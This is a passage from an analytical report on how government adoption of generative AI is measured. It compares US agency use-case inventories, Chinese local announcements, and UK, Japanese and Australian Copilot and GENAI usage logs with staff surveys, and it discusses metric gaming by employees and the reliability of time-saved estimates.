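Even the 70% needs correcting, because NASA's count rose from 18 use cases to 425 in a year. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it was now reporting research projects it had previously left out. The rest of the government's count grew by about half, from 2,115 to 3,186. The Energy Department reported 340 use cases, 330% more than the year before. Research may account for part of that increase too, since the department attributed an earlier jump in its total to a clarification of what counted as research. Excluding both agencies, growth was about 40%.

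OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) generally exempted research and development, but not projects that already affected decisions about people or had an agreement to go into operation. The 2025 rules exempt only basic and applied research, and agencies must list research meant to build an application for their own use. This adds a large class of laboratory projects to the total.

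A second change has the opposite effect, and it matters more to anyone studying generative AI. FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024) explained that OMB considered leaving routine work with unmodified commercial products out of the 2024 inventory, but dropped that exemption from the final text. For 2025, OMB listed 20 common uses that an agency may report together, once, however many offices have them. The list includes writing first drafts, improving written work, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and generating code, which are the main things office staff do with a chatbot. The most widespread uses of generative AI are therefore now largely reported in a separate certificate, and the headline total mostly counts other uses. If half a million more civil servants started drafting letters with a chatbot next year, the inventory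 might not gain any entries.

Agencies still list some of these tools individually, and 102 entries in 2025 name a version of Copilot. The required fields do not include the number of people who use the system.

The only count confined to generative AI is in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), which found that generative use cases at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. All AI use cases at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110, so generative AI grew from 6% of the total to 25% and supplied nearly half of the growth. The comparison covers the same agencies in both years, so the rise cannot be explained by additional agencies reporting. The new 2024 rules can explain some of it, and Brookings thinks that clearer guidance in both 2024 and 2025 raised the totals alongside real expansion. A ninefold increase is too large to come from reporting changes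 alone, but it is an increase in projects, not users, and the 250 added entries could serve a million people or a few hundred.

An agency's total number of use cases also does not show how much it relies on AI. NASA told FedScoop that most of its systems are still in research or discovery. According to Brookings, the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, reported about 33 use cases, 17 of which support service delivery and benefits. Far more people would notice the failure of one of those 17 than the failure of a hundred of NASA's.

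The stage of development helps a little in interpreting the count. Global Government Forum reported that half of the 3,611 use cases were deployed or in pilots, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed. Together, these figures suggest that about 1,100 to 1,400 were in full operation. The entries closest to institutional dependence are the 445 that agencies label "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, including one for summarising clinical data. The definition of that label has also changed. The 2024 test was whether the AI "significantly influenced" an outcome, which is easier to meet, and 32 use cases lost the designation when the wording changed. A forecaster who wants to track dependence over time could start with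 these entries, match them by name from year to year and read what each one does.

### Britain and China

Britain has no equivalent total. When an MP asked in April 2025 which generative AI models the public sector was using, the minister, Feryal Clark, referred to the records of individual tools that departments publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Even within HMRC, Mitton said it was "almost impossible" to follow all the AI activity. Teams there had bought similar tools without knowing about each other, and the department is now building a single entry point for AI projects. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, advertised for someone to take charge of "championing, coordinating and tracking" AI adoption across departments (Civil Service World's *Cabinet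 Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026)). A central count would be useful, but it would be better if the person compiling it were not also responsible for increasing adoption.

The nearest thing to a count of adoption by local governments in China is a tally of announcements. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, city and district governments across the country announced within weeks that they had connected it to their systems. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI digital employees" that February. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a city can run one on its own servers, and no supplier has a list of accounts that could confirm the claim. An announcement may describe a working service that handles residents' requests or a test page that officials barely used. Officials have good reason to announce a launch, but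 few will announce that they have quietly switched a system off. A tally of launches can therefore only rise, like a count of people who have ever used a tool. It is good evidence of how quickly local officials responded to a national enthusiasm. The text-detection estimate by Atkinson and O'Bryan, though uncertain, is a better starting point for measuring use because it is based on documents that officials produced.

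### Goodhart's law

The figures so far mislead mainly because people read them as measuring something else. The count itself can also be distorted when the people it covers have a reason to raise it. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The better-known version is that a measure made into a target stops being a good measure.

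If nobody is monitoring them, staff open a chatbot when they expect it to help, so the number of users rises and falls with its usefulness. A target gives staff a second reason to open it, and the number of users doesn't show how many opened it for each reason.

The invented department described earlier has 2,400 weekly users, who spend 4,800 hours a week with the tool. Its head announces a target of 4,000 weekly users and a leaderboard that ranks the divisions. Within a month, 1,600 more people are asking the chatbot one question every Friday, which takes them two minutes each. The department has met its target and weekly users are up by 67%, but time spent with the tool has risen by only 53 hours a week, or 1%. The letters team depends on the tool as much as before. A curve fitted to the count of weekly users would show the department moving rapidly towards its adoption ceiling.

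Changing the target changes how people game it. If a department rewards prompts, people will split one request into five. If it rewards hours of use, they can leave a chat window open all day. The hardest measures to fake are those that take work to produce, such as the number of letters each person answers to an acceptable standard.

Pressure to use AI can also come without an explicit target, most clearly in Pete Hegseth's order to log in to GenAI.mil. Less obviously, software that runs by default can also raise counts. OMB's list of common AI uses includes unlocking a phone by face recognition, planning a route with a map application and letting software sort incoming email. An agency can truthfully certify all of these without any employee having decided to use AI. Logs could have the same problem if a supplier's dashboard counts everyone who attended an automatically summarised meeting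 as an active user, including those who did not read the summary.

Evidence that staff deliberately inflate their AI use comes from business. Press reports in 2026 described employees at large technology companies running AI tools on needless tasks to climb internal rankings, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are the fragments of text by which suppliers measure use. None of those reports concerned a government, but few governments publish the logs that would reveal such padding, and public servants have distorted other figures under pressure. The English health service, for example, required ambulances to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found in 2006 that some services had recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under that limit.

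Their method also applies to targets for AI use. Where an office has a target of, say, five prompts a week, a forecaster with access to the logs can check how many people stop at exactly five. Without logs, it still helps to find out when the target began and treat the figures before and after that date as separate series.

### When a push creates a habit

There is a good case that pressure to try a tool is useful and that the users it produces are real. People have to try a chatbot on their own work to learn what it is good for, and busy people put that off. An order or a free licence gets them past the first attempt. Some will find a use they would not otherwise have found, and colleagues will copy them. On this view, the 1,600 Friday users are worth having because their trials can lead to regular use, and an early count that exaggerates regular use may be a fair guide to its later level.

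Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that GSA launched the OneGov deals because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchase, and that agencies are increasingly integrating AI into their regular operations. She was announcing the next deal at the time and gave no figures for that increase. The Pentagon offers somewhat firmer evidence that trying AI leads to regular use. Nine months after it ordered staff to log in, an official estimated that half a million people were using generative AI nearly every day. But staff were also getting better models and seeing colleagues use them, and no one can say how many of the half million would have started anyway.

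A forecaster needs to know the size of the effect. Suppose that 200 of the 1,600 Friday users come to like the tool and settle at two hours a week. That adds 400 hours, or 8%, to the department's weekly total, which is a respectable gain from a leaderboard but far below the 67% rise in the count. If 800 did so, the gain would be about a third. The two outcomes look the same on the day the department meets its target and differ only after the leaderboard comes down or the free period ends. Federal agencies, for example, have to pay from October 2026 for the ChatGPT use they had been getting for $1. A forecaster would therefore want to know how many of those who joined during the push were still using the tool three months after it stopped.

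## Measuring use from usage logs: the UK Copilot trials

Usage logs can show whether people keep using a tool after they first try it. Britain has published log results from two trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, both covering October to December 2024. About 80% of licence holders were active users in the larger trial, compared with 64% or 30% in the smaller one, depending on the time window used to count active users. Both reports can be right, because the choice of window greatly affects the adoption rate.

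These data are two years old. Copilot ran on much weaker models then, most of the users were new to it, and they knew the trial would end in December. The levels of use are a poor guide to 2026, but the gaps between daily, weekly and monthly counts will probably last longer, because they depend on how often people have work that suits the tool.

### Three windows on one product

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the larger trial. The service, which leads on shared technology for British departments, gave licences to 20,000 staff in twelve organisations, including HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). None of the twelve had previously tried Copilot with more than 300 people. The service collected figures from Microsoft's dashboard for 14,500 of the users, and the organisations had no data on the rest. It counted anyone with at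 least one interaction in the previous 30 days as an active user, and measured active users as a share of licence holders.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) was one of the twelve, with 1,000 licences. Its own report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), uses weekly and daily figures from the same dashboard.

| | Cross-government trial | DBT |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
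| Active in the previous 30 days | 83% at the peak, then about 80% | not published |
| Active in a week | not published | 64% on average, 68% at most |
| Active on a working day | not published | 30% on average |
| Active on any day, weekends included | not published | 21% on average, 50% at most |
| Actions per user over 63 working days | not published | 72, or 1.14 a day |

Both reports can be right, because the adoption rate depends on the period over which use is counted. An employee who uses Copilot only to summarise a meeting every second Tuesday is active in every 30-day window, in half of all weeks and on one working day in ten. An office of people like her would have an adoption rate of 100%, 50% or 10% for the same behaviour.

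DBT's figures imply that its weekly users opened Copilot on an average of 2.3 days a week. If 30% of licence holders are active on an average working day, that makes 1.5 active days per licence holder in a five-day week, all from the 64% who were active that week. Anyone active in a week also counts as active over a 30-day period that includes it, so DBT's 30-day rate was probably at least the 68% of its best week. That leaves a gap of about 12 points to the cross-government rate, which differences between the staff involved could easily explain. For instance, DBT assigned about 30% of its licences at random, so some went to people who had not asked for one.

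DBT warns that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, because each department chose its own methods and aims. This matters most for satisfaction and time saved, where the questions differed, and less for the usage logs, since both reports used the same dashboard.

A long window is slow to register a decline. The cross-government rate stayed near 80% to the end of December, but this doesn't show that use held steady over Christmas. The 30-day window ending on 31 December began on 2 December and included three ordinary working weeks, so someone who last used Copilot on 3 December still counted as active on 31 December. A daily count shows a drop immediately, and DBT's fell to about 1% every weekend. However, a daily count also misses people who are on leave or work part-time, and DBT did not adjust for either. A short window is better for detecting when people give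 up the tool, and a long one is better for estimating how many staff have any use for it.

Logs were missing for 5,500 people, so the cross-government rate could be anywhere from about 58%, if none of them was active, to about 86%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably near 80%, because it is more likely that organisations couldn't extract the data than that these people never opened the tool.

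DBT recorded its highest daily figure, 50%, on 8 October, while it was still handing out licences. It gave them to volunteers first, so the early percentages probably describe its keenest staff. In any launch where enthusiasts get the tool first, the rate can start high and fall as licences reach everyone else, even if no one uses the tool less.

### What the software counts as use

An adoption rate also depends on how the supplier defines use. In its dashboard guide, Microsoft defines an active user as someone who took at least one intentional action with Copilot in the previous 28 days. An automatically generated summary counts only if the user looks at it, so attending a summarised meeting does not by itself make someone an active user. The number of active users can exceed the number of licences, because people who lose a licence are still counted until their last action is more than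 28 days old.

Analysts can also change the definition of "active". Microsoft's separate adoption report lets them require at least one active day in the whole period, one in every four weeks, or one in every week. Two analysts in the same department could therefore run the same report on the same logs and publish different but accurate rates.

All three versions count someone as active on a day if they take just one action, whether that is a single click or part of an afternoon's drafting. This threshold matters as much as the window. The current dashboard also groups users by whether they took one to five, six to ten, or eleven or more actions in a period. Even the top group is easy to join, since eleven actions over 28 days is about one every second working day.

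Logs contain errors too. From June 2025 to February 2026, the dashboard undercounted email drafts and email summaries, but not total active users. A forecaster who saw email use fall in late 2025 should check whether the data predate Microsoft's correction. Microsoft calculates the dashboard's "Copilot assisted hours" by multiplying counts of actions by factors from its own research, so the hours add little information about how intensively people use Copilot beyond the counts themselves.

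### What an average of 1.14 hides

DBT could not see what individual licence holders did, because the dashboard supplied only totals and percentages. It therefore could not say how many people relied on Copilot every day and how many had tried it twice. Its report concludes that "around 30% used it at least once per working day", which a reader could take to mean that 300 people used it daily. The 30% is the share active on an average day, and the people who make it up may change from one day to the next. (The same doubt hangs over the Pentagon's estimate of half a million near-daily users, if it came from a daily average.)

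Two invented departments show how much patterns of use can differ when the totals are the same. Each has 1,000 licence holders who together take 72,000 actions over 63 working days, as DBT's did. In both, 360 people never use the tool. In the first department, the other 640 use it about equally, on two or three days a week. In the second, 100 people use it nine times every working day, and the other 540 use it about twice a week.

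| | Even use | Concentrated use |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 360 | 360 |
| Users, with actions each over the trial | 640, with about 112 | 540, with about 28, and 100, with 567 |
| Active in a week | 64% | 64% |
| Active on an average working day | 30% | 30% |
| Actions per person per working day | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| People who use it every working day | 0 | 100 |
| People with 11 or more actions in 28 days | 640 | 100 |
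| Share of actions by the busiest fifth of users | 20% | 80% |

DBT's published averages fit both departments equally well. If the supplier withdrew the tool, every user in the first department would lose a modest convenience, while in the second 540 people would hardly notice and 100 would have to change how they work. Only a distribution of use across people could distinguish the two cases. A fairly coarse one would be enough, because the dashboard's top band of eleven or more actions holds 640 people in the first department and 100 in the second.

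The Copilot dashboard began grouping users by number of actions in late January 2025, just after the trials, according to Microsoft (2025). That October, the company announced an export of six months of data by user and week, with a code in place of each name (Microsoft (2025)). Departments that still use Copilot can therefore publish the distribution of actions across users, which DBT could not.

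It is also unclear whether DBT's average of 72 actions per user covers all 1,000 licence holders or only active users. Another of the company's reports counts only active users in its average number of prompts per user (Microsoft). If DBT's figure also leaves out people who did nothing, the average across all licence holders was lower.

Newer logs from Japan show which of the two hypothetical departments is more realistic. The Digital Agency sorted the 944 staff who used its GENAI platform between May and July 2025 by how often they used it.

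| Uses in three months | Staff |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 178 |
| 5 to 9 | 126 |
| 10 to 29 | 232 |
| 30 to 99 | 224 |
| 100 or more | 184 |

The average was about 70 uses per person, almost the same as DBT's 72 actions. But the median person used GENAI between 10 and 29 times, so the average is well above typical use.

The bands also give a range for how concentrated use was. Staff entered 65,032 prompts in all. If everyone in the four lower bands had been at the top of their band, they would have entered 30,750, leaving 34,282, or 53%, for the 184 heaviest users. If they had all been at the bottom, the heaviest users would have entered 85%. So about a fifth of the people who tried the tool accounted for between 53% and 85% of its use, averaging three to five prompts each per working day. In the invented departments, the busiest fifth accounts for either 20% or 80% of use, so the agency's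 staff were nearer the concentrated case.

There is probably a similar split behind DBT's 1.14, but one agency whose staff used a different product cannot settle the question for Britain. The Japanese government could settle it for a far larger workforce, because it now has a dashboard for GENAI across the ministries. The Digital Agency plans to release the dashboard's software and design as open source around February 2027, but the logs will stay private.

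### Who answers a survey about a tool

The cross-government trial also had a survey, which went out towards the end of the trial and drew 7,115 replies, about 36% of the 20,000. Of those who replied, 39% said they used Copilot several times a day, and another 43% said they used it at least several times a week. Only 2% said they had not used it at all.

The logs suggest much lighter use than the survey. If the answers were typical of all licence holders, and the 43% used Copilot on just two days in five, at least 56% would have been active on an average working day. In DBT's logs the figure was 30%. Leave and part-time work explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The gap is as large within individual programs. In the survey, 34% said they used Copilot daily in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging program, 33% in Outlook and 25% in Word. In DBT's logs, the figure for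 each program was 10% to 15% of licence holders. The comparison is rough because the two populations overlap but are not the same, though the logs show lower use in every case.

Much of the difference between the survey and the logs comes from who answered the survey. Daily users have opinions about the tool and may hope to keep it, while people who gave up early have little reason to reply. In the logs, about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in any 30-day period, but only 2% of survey respondents were non-users. These groups are not quite comparable, because some inactive licence holders had used Copilot earlier. If the 39% of respondents who reported using Copilot several times a day answered accurately, they were about 2,800 people, so at least 14% of all licence holders used it that often. The true share is between 14% and 39%, and probably well below 39%.

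DBT's evaluation shows how strong this selection can be. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary of their Copilot use for a week, and 300 usable diaries came back, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers held about 70% of the licences but sent in 82% of the diaries. Roughly 35% of volunteers responded, compared with 18% of the people who had received a licence at random. DBT found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and decided not to weight the results. But the test covered only people who had replied, so it could not show whether the random recipients who did not reply were as satisfied as those who did.

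The Japanese agency's figures allow a cleaner check, because the survey and the logs cover the same staff and platform. Of the 110 people who answered the questionnaire, 31 said they used GENAI every day and 49 said several times a week, or 73% in total. In the logs, no more than 385 of about 1,200 staff, or 32%, used it in any one week. The respondents could all have answered accurately, since the 80 regular users fit within the 385. The questionnaire reached mostly people who already used the tool.

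Australia has published no comparable logs, so its evidence on frequency rests on what staff reported. Its government tried Copilot in the first half of 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. In the Digital Transformation Agency's evaluation, a third of participants said they used the tool daily, and the rest used it "a few times a week" or less, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. The agency called this use "moderate", yet 86% of participants wanted to keep the tool. Wanting to keep Copilot was therefore a poor sign of frequent use, and forecasters should not use approval ratings as a substitute for data on frequency.

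The Australian respondents were also unusual. They had volunteered for the trial, and the final survey's 831 replies equalled about 14% of the licences. According to the survey's appendix (Digital Transformation Agency), service delivery staff, who deal with the public, are 25.5% of public service employees but were 4% of respondents, while computing staff are 5% of employees but were 22% of respondents. Senior managers were over-represented too. Nearly all of this would tend to raise reported use, so the one-in-three figure is better read as an upper limit on daily use among licence holders than as an estimate.

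Japan's newest figures also come from a survey. The Digital Agency received 6,439 replies from ministry staff in August and September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). That is about 4% of the 180,000 people with access. The satisfaction rate of 71.7% covers only those who used GENAI at least weekly, which leaves out most people who had tried it and lost interest. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that 31.2% of respondents hardly or never used the platform.

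### From minutes saved to work done

The best-known result of the British trial is that Copilot saved its users 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service got this figure from the same survey, which asked people to choose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". The service gave each person the midpoint of their chosen range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. Over a year of working days, 26 minutes a day adds up to the 13 days that the service also reports.

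Three features of the method affect the 26-minute average. Counting "more than an hour" as exactly an hour pulls it down. The list of answers had no option for people who lost time, which pushes it up. In Australia, up to 7% of participants reported that Copilot added time to some activities. The largest effect comes from the missing 64% of licence holders. If they had all saved nothing, the average across the 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. A forecaster can use 9 to 26 minutes as a range if people estimate their own savings well. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Arzilli, Lynch and Page), a separate study of the same product, put the saving at 19 minutes a day.

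DBT's 300 diary-keepers recorded 1,424 tasks, noting how long each took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The difference is the raw saving. DBT then subtracted the time spent on tasks where people did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was available. Most such studies do not make this deduction.

Suppose an official makes an image for a slide in half an hour, and drawing it by hand would have taken two hours. The raw saving is an hour and a half. But if the slide would otherwise have had no image, DBT records a saving of minus 30 minutes, because the official spent that time on something new. This adjustment changed the recorded savings far more for some kinds of task than for others.

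| Task | Raw hours saved per task | After both deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying each average by the number of diary entries gives roughly 1,400 hours saved before the deductions and 600 after. More than half of the apparent saving came from work nobody would otherwise have done or results nobody used. The remaining 600 hours amount to about 24 minutes a working day for each diary-keeper, close to the cross-government figure. Both figures come from the minority who replied, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If the other licence holders saved nothing, DBT's average falls to about 8 minutes a day.

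The deduction may be too harsh, because new work can be worth doing. An official who summarises a research paper she would never have had time to read has gained something, even if the diary shows a loss. But a forecast of dependence should leave new work out, because if the tool disappeared, the department could drop those tasks and still do everything it did before.

DBT also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 for the others, and did it better. On a data exercise in Excel they were slower, at 25 minutes against about 21, and less accurate, although data analysis had one of the largest raw time savings in the diaries. Each comparison had only two or three people on each side, so a difference in skill could explain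 any single result, but the Excel exercise suggests that people can believe a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

DBT found no robust evidence that the time saved led to more or better output. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of its evaluation, and it collected little data on this and had no measurements from before the trial. The evaluation could therefore have missed a small or scattered gain. Six colleagues without licences, whom the department consulted as a control group, noticed no improvement in licence holders' work. Some users told interviewers that they spent the time on policy work, and others that they went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch. The cross-government trial could not establish how people used the time either.

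In the cross-government survey, 63% of respondents believed their productivity would fall without Copilot, but they still had it when they answered. DBT held its interviews in February 2025, after it had withdrawn the licences. Some users had found it hard to readjust, and the difficulty seemed greater among those with disabilities. One interviewee with a hearing disability said Copilot had let them relax more in meetings without worrying about missing key details. The department interviewed only 13 licence holders, too few to estimate how common such reliance on Copilot was.

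## Checking what staff report, and finding the use that logs miss

A usage log covers one tool, usually the one the department pays for. It misses an official who drafts a letter with ChatGPT on her own phone, and a colleague who uses a chatbot supplied by another part of government. Surveys can cover both people, and can also collect estimates of how long the letter would have taken by hand. But the answers depend on how well staff remember, how honest they are and who replies. A forecaster who uses surveys to fill the gaps in the logs therefore also needs the logs to check the answers.

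### Staff who bring their own tools

In the Re:State survey that Hill reports, 30% of civil servants used AI at work, and 59% of those used outside tools at least sometimes. These figures roughly indicate how much use official logs miss in Britain. The 59% includes both people who never use an official tool and people who mostly use one but occasionally use others, so the amount logs miss depends on how many people are in each group.

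If the same shares held in a department of 10,000 people, 3,000 would use AI at work. Of these, 1,230 would use only official tools and 1,770 would use outside tools at least sometimes. If all 1,770 also used official tools, the logs of those tools would include every AI user. If none did, the logs would include only 1,230 people. If half did, the logs would include 2,115, and the department would undercount its AI users by about 30%.

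The same department can also overstate its adoption. Suppose it has bought 8,000 licences and 6,000 people have opened the tool at least once. A minister who announces either number as "users" claims two to nearly three times the actual number, while the dashboard for the official tool shows too few. These errors do not reliably cancel, because the undercount depends on how many staff prefer other tools and the overcount depends on which total the press office picks.

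If the department blocked public chatbots on its network and the 885 people missing from the logs moved to the official tool, that tool's user count would rise from 2,115 to 3,000, or 42%, within weeks. A curve fitted to the official count would show rapid adoption, even though no one had started using AI or increased their use. If a much better model then came out and the department's supplier was slow to offer it, staff might return to private accounts, making the official count fall while total use rose.

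In the Japanese Digital Agency's first survey of GENAI across ministries, 3,078 of 6,439 respondents used it at least once a week, 日本時事新聞 reports. Of the 3,361 who rarely or never used it, 994 said one reason was that they constantly used another AI service. Counting them brings regular AI users to 4,072, or 63% of respondents, and GENAI's logs would miss about a quarter of these users. If all 994 switched to GENAI, its weekly users would grow by about a third, but the number of AI users would stay the same.

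Much of that other use may be official. Returns to the Digital Agency show that most ministries had already opened a system to all their staff before GENAI arrived, and anyone content with that tool had little reason to change. Combining the logs of all official tools, and counting each person only once, might therefore recover many of the 994. A survey could settle this by asking separately about other official tools and private accounts. Re:State's question comes closer to doing so than the Japanese one.

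Surveys probably understate unsanctioned use, since some staff will not admit to it. Re:State's respondents may have been more candid than they would be with their own department, because Re:State is an outside body. Forecasters also can't expect to find the missing use in output figures. Hill warns that staff who take up tools by themselves may use the time saved to make their day slightly easier, while staffing and procedures stay the same.

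### Who answered, and what they were asked

Re:State's 30% is compatible with the 55% that Esnaashari and colleagues found among British public sector workers in March 2025. Esnaashari and colleagues asked whether people had used generative AI, which includes anyone who tried it once, whereas Re:State asked whether people were using AI in their work. The public sector also includes teachers and nurses, whom Re:State's survey of civil servants left out. Putting both figures on one curve would make it appear that use had nearly halved within a year.

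The main surveys differ as much in whom they reached as in what they asked.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re:State, 2025 (Hill) | 1,265 UK civil servants | Are you using AI in your work? | 30% yes; 59% of those use outside tools at least sometimes |
| DWP, February 2025 (Arzilli and colleagues) | 1,713 Copilot licence holders, about 48% of the total | How often do you use Copilot? | 65% daily, another 30% weekly |
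| GENAI, August to September 2026 (日本時事新聞) | 6,439 Japanese government staff, about 4% of those with access | How often do you use GENAI? | 10% nearly every day, 48% at least weekly, 21% not registered |

A fourth source is larger than the other three combined. InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains American public servants, collected 106,300 answers from people about to start one of its courses between June 2024 and May 2026. Blake (2026) reports in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* that 51% had never used generative AI and another 14% had tried it privately but never at work. The remaining 35% or so had used it at work.

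Blake's opening line applies the 51% to US government workers in general, although Blake later notes that the sample is voluntary and not representative. With 106,300 answers, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.3 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't correct for the differences between people who sign up for an introductory course and people who don't. Beginners have more reason to enrol, which would make non-use look more common than it is, while people with no interest in AI are less likely to enrol, which would make it look rarer. The answers don't show which effect is larger.

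The InnovateUS figure also pools two years of answers, during which use of these tools probably changed a great deal. If the same number of people enrolled each month, the pooled figure would be 51% whether the share of newcomers fell steadily from 71% to 31% or stayed at 51% throughout. A forecaster needs the answers by quarter, which would show a trend even in a biased sample, as long as the same sort of people kept enrolling.

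InnovateUS trains public employees in all 50 states, so its answers reveal little about federal staff in particular. The government's own employee survey is the obvious way to learn about them. *The federal employee survey should reveal what is really driving AI resistance* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary published in November, argued that managers should find out what employees are resisting before calling them resistant to AI. The same survey could ask which AI tools people used in the past seven days and who supplied each one. Most claims about federal use rest on counts of access and officials' estimates, which cannot answer either question. About 2,000 replies from a random sample would be enough to estimate a share near 30% to within two points, and would be far more useful than 100,000 answers from volunteers.

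Japan's survey comes closer to a cross-section of staff than the InnovateUS data do. The Digital Agency sent a 22-question web form to staff across the ministries, and 62% of the replies came from regional offices. A fifth of respondents had not registered for GENAI, and 21% used it at least three times a week. In the agency's 2025 questionnaire to its own staff, 73% of respondents used the platform several times a week or more. But so few of the staff in the Digital Agency's trial replied to the new survey that its 48% weekly rate describes the respondents, not the workforce. The rate could easily be ten or twenty points too high for the workforce, and the error could be measured only from the platform's logs.

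People's reasons for not using the tools are more useful than the usage levels because they bear on where a diffusion curve might flatten. In Japan, 35% of the rare users and non-users did not know how to use GENAI, and 28% saw no need for it in their work. Among Americans in the InnovateUS sample who did not use generative AI at all, 23% did not know how and 28% thought it did not apply to their role. Training can reach people who don't know how. People who see no need may never use the tools, though some will change their minds as the tools improve. Another 19% of the American non-users were unsure whether they were allowed to use AI, which an employer can resolve with one clear email.

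The Digital Agency plans a second survey for around January 2027. By then staff will have had three months with a new set of AI agents, and the agency will have been training people who had not registered. If the weekly rate rises, the cause could be the agents, the training or a change in who replies. Asking the same 6,439 people again would rule out a change in who replies.

### Time saved as a check on intensity

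Surveys can also help measure intensity of use by asking how much time the tool saves. If a department's staff save four hours a week with a chatbot, they must be using it for a substantial share of their work, which can't be true if they save only ten minutes. Published estimates cover nearly that whole range.

| Trial | Whose savings | Reported saving per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | participants in a 30,000-person trial | about 3.6 hours (43 minutes a day) |
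| 12 UK departments | 7,115 people who answered the survey | about 2.2 hours (26 minutes a day) |
| Japan, GENAI | 3,078 people who used it at least weekly | about 1.8 hours |
| HMRC | holders of 3,000 licences allocated at random, after adjustment | about 1 hour |

The NHS figure comes from *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026). Hill compares three of the British trials and concludes that their results differed because departments rolled out the same software differently. That may be part of the reason, but the trials also differed in whom they asked and how they calculated the saving.

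The Japanese estimate of time saved depends heavily on which respondents are included. The Digital Agency asked weekly users to choose a range, such as one to three hours, for the change in their weekly working time. It took the midpoint of each range and counted both "almost unchanged" and "don't know" as zero, which gave an average saving of 1.83 hours a week. Recalculating from the published percentages gives exactly the same figure. Of these users, 35% reported almost no change, while the 8% who reported saving five hours or more account for nearly two fifths of the total. If the rare users and non-users saved nothing, the average across all 6,439 respondents falls to about 52 minutes a week.

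Counting hours also leaves out some of what changed. One respondent described writing guidelines in about three months without a contractor, work that contractors had previously done in six months to a year. That probably saved the ministry a good deal of money and increased the respondent's hours.

### What a comparison group adds

Users who are asked how much time a tool saves them have to imagine a week without it. DWP tried to avoid this by also surveying people who did not have the tool. The department had given Copilot licences to 3,549 head-office staff, but none to Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public. Licences were first come, first served, and staff often got one at the suggestion of a manager or colleague. In early 2025 the department surveyed all the licence holders and a random sample of 9,300 other staff with a similar spread of grades and business areas. It received 1,716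 replies from licence holders and 2,535 from the others. Arzilli and colleagues then compared how much time the two groups reported spending on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

The comparison gave an estimated saving of 19 minutes a day. Licence holders reported much more when asked directly. Of these, 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% between half an hour and an hour, and 27% less than half an hour. Taking midpoints and counting the top answer as an hour, as the cross-government trial did, gives an average of about 37 minutes, so the comparison appears to have halved the estimate.

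DWP's 19 minutes should not be compared directly with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial, because they measure different things. DWP also published a saving for each of the eight tasks, from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and the average of the eight is 19. DWP's headline figure therefore seems to be the saving on a typical task rather than the total for a day. Someone who did all eight tasks would save 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day, but most licence holders reported saving less than an hour. The most likely explanation is that people are poor at estimating how long they spend on separate tasks, and small errors add up over eight of them.

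Licence holders reported spending 19 minutes a day less than other staff on scheduling meetings, twice the gap for writing up meetings. But DBT's diary-keepers recorded no saving on scheduling, and meeting notes were among the most common uses that DWP's interviewees described. If the tool does little for scheduling, some of that gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of staff or in how they answered.

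DWP knew that the groups differed, because people who volunteer for an AI trial tend to like AI, so its analysts adjusted the comparison in steps. The unadjusted estimate was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, gender, job and health raised it only to 11 or 12 minutes, and also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19.

That is the opposite of what one would expect if enthusiasts were exaggerating. DWP's explanation is that keen staff spend longer on these tasks even without Copilot, perhaps because they like to polish their emails or keep searching. If so, a raw comparison understates the time Copilot saves them, and the adjustment corrects for this. This may be right, but DWP asked licence holders about their original interest after they had used Copilot for months, and those who enjoyed it may well remember having been keen from the start. The adjustment would then partly sort people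 by how well the trial went for them, which would distort the result. DWP acknowledges this risk. The estimate for job satisfaction did shrink with the same adjustments, from 0.70 to 0.56 points on a seven-point scale.

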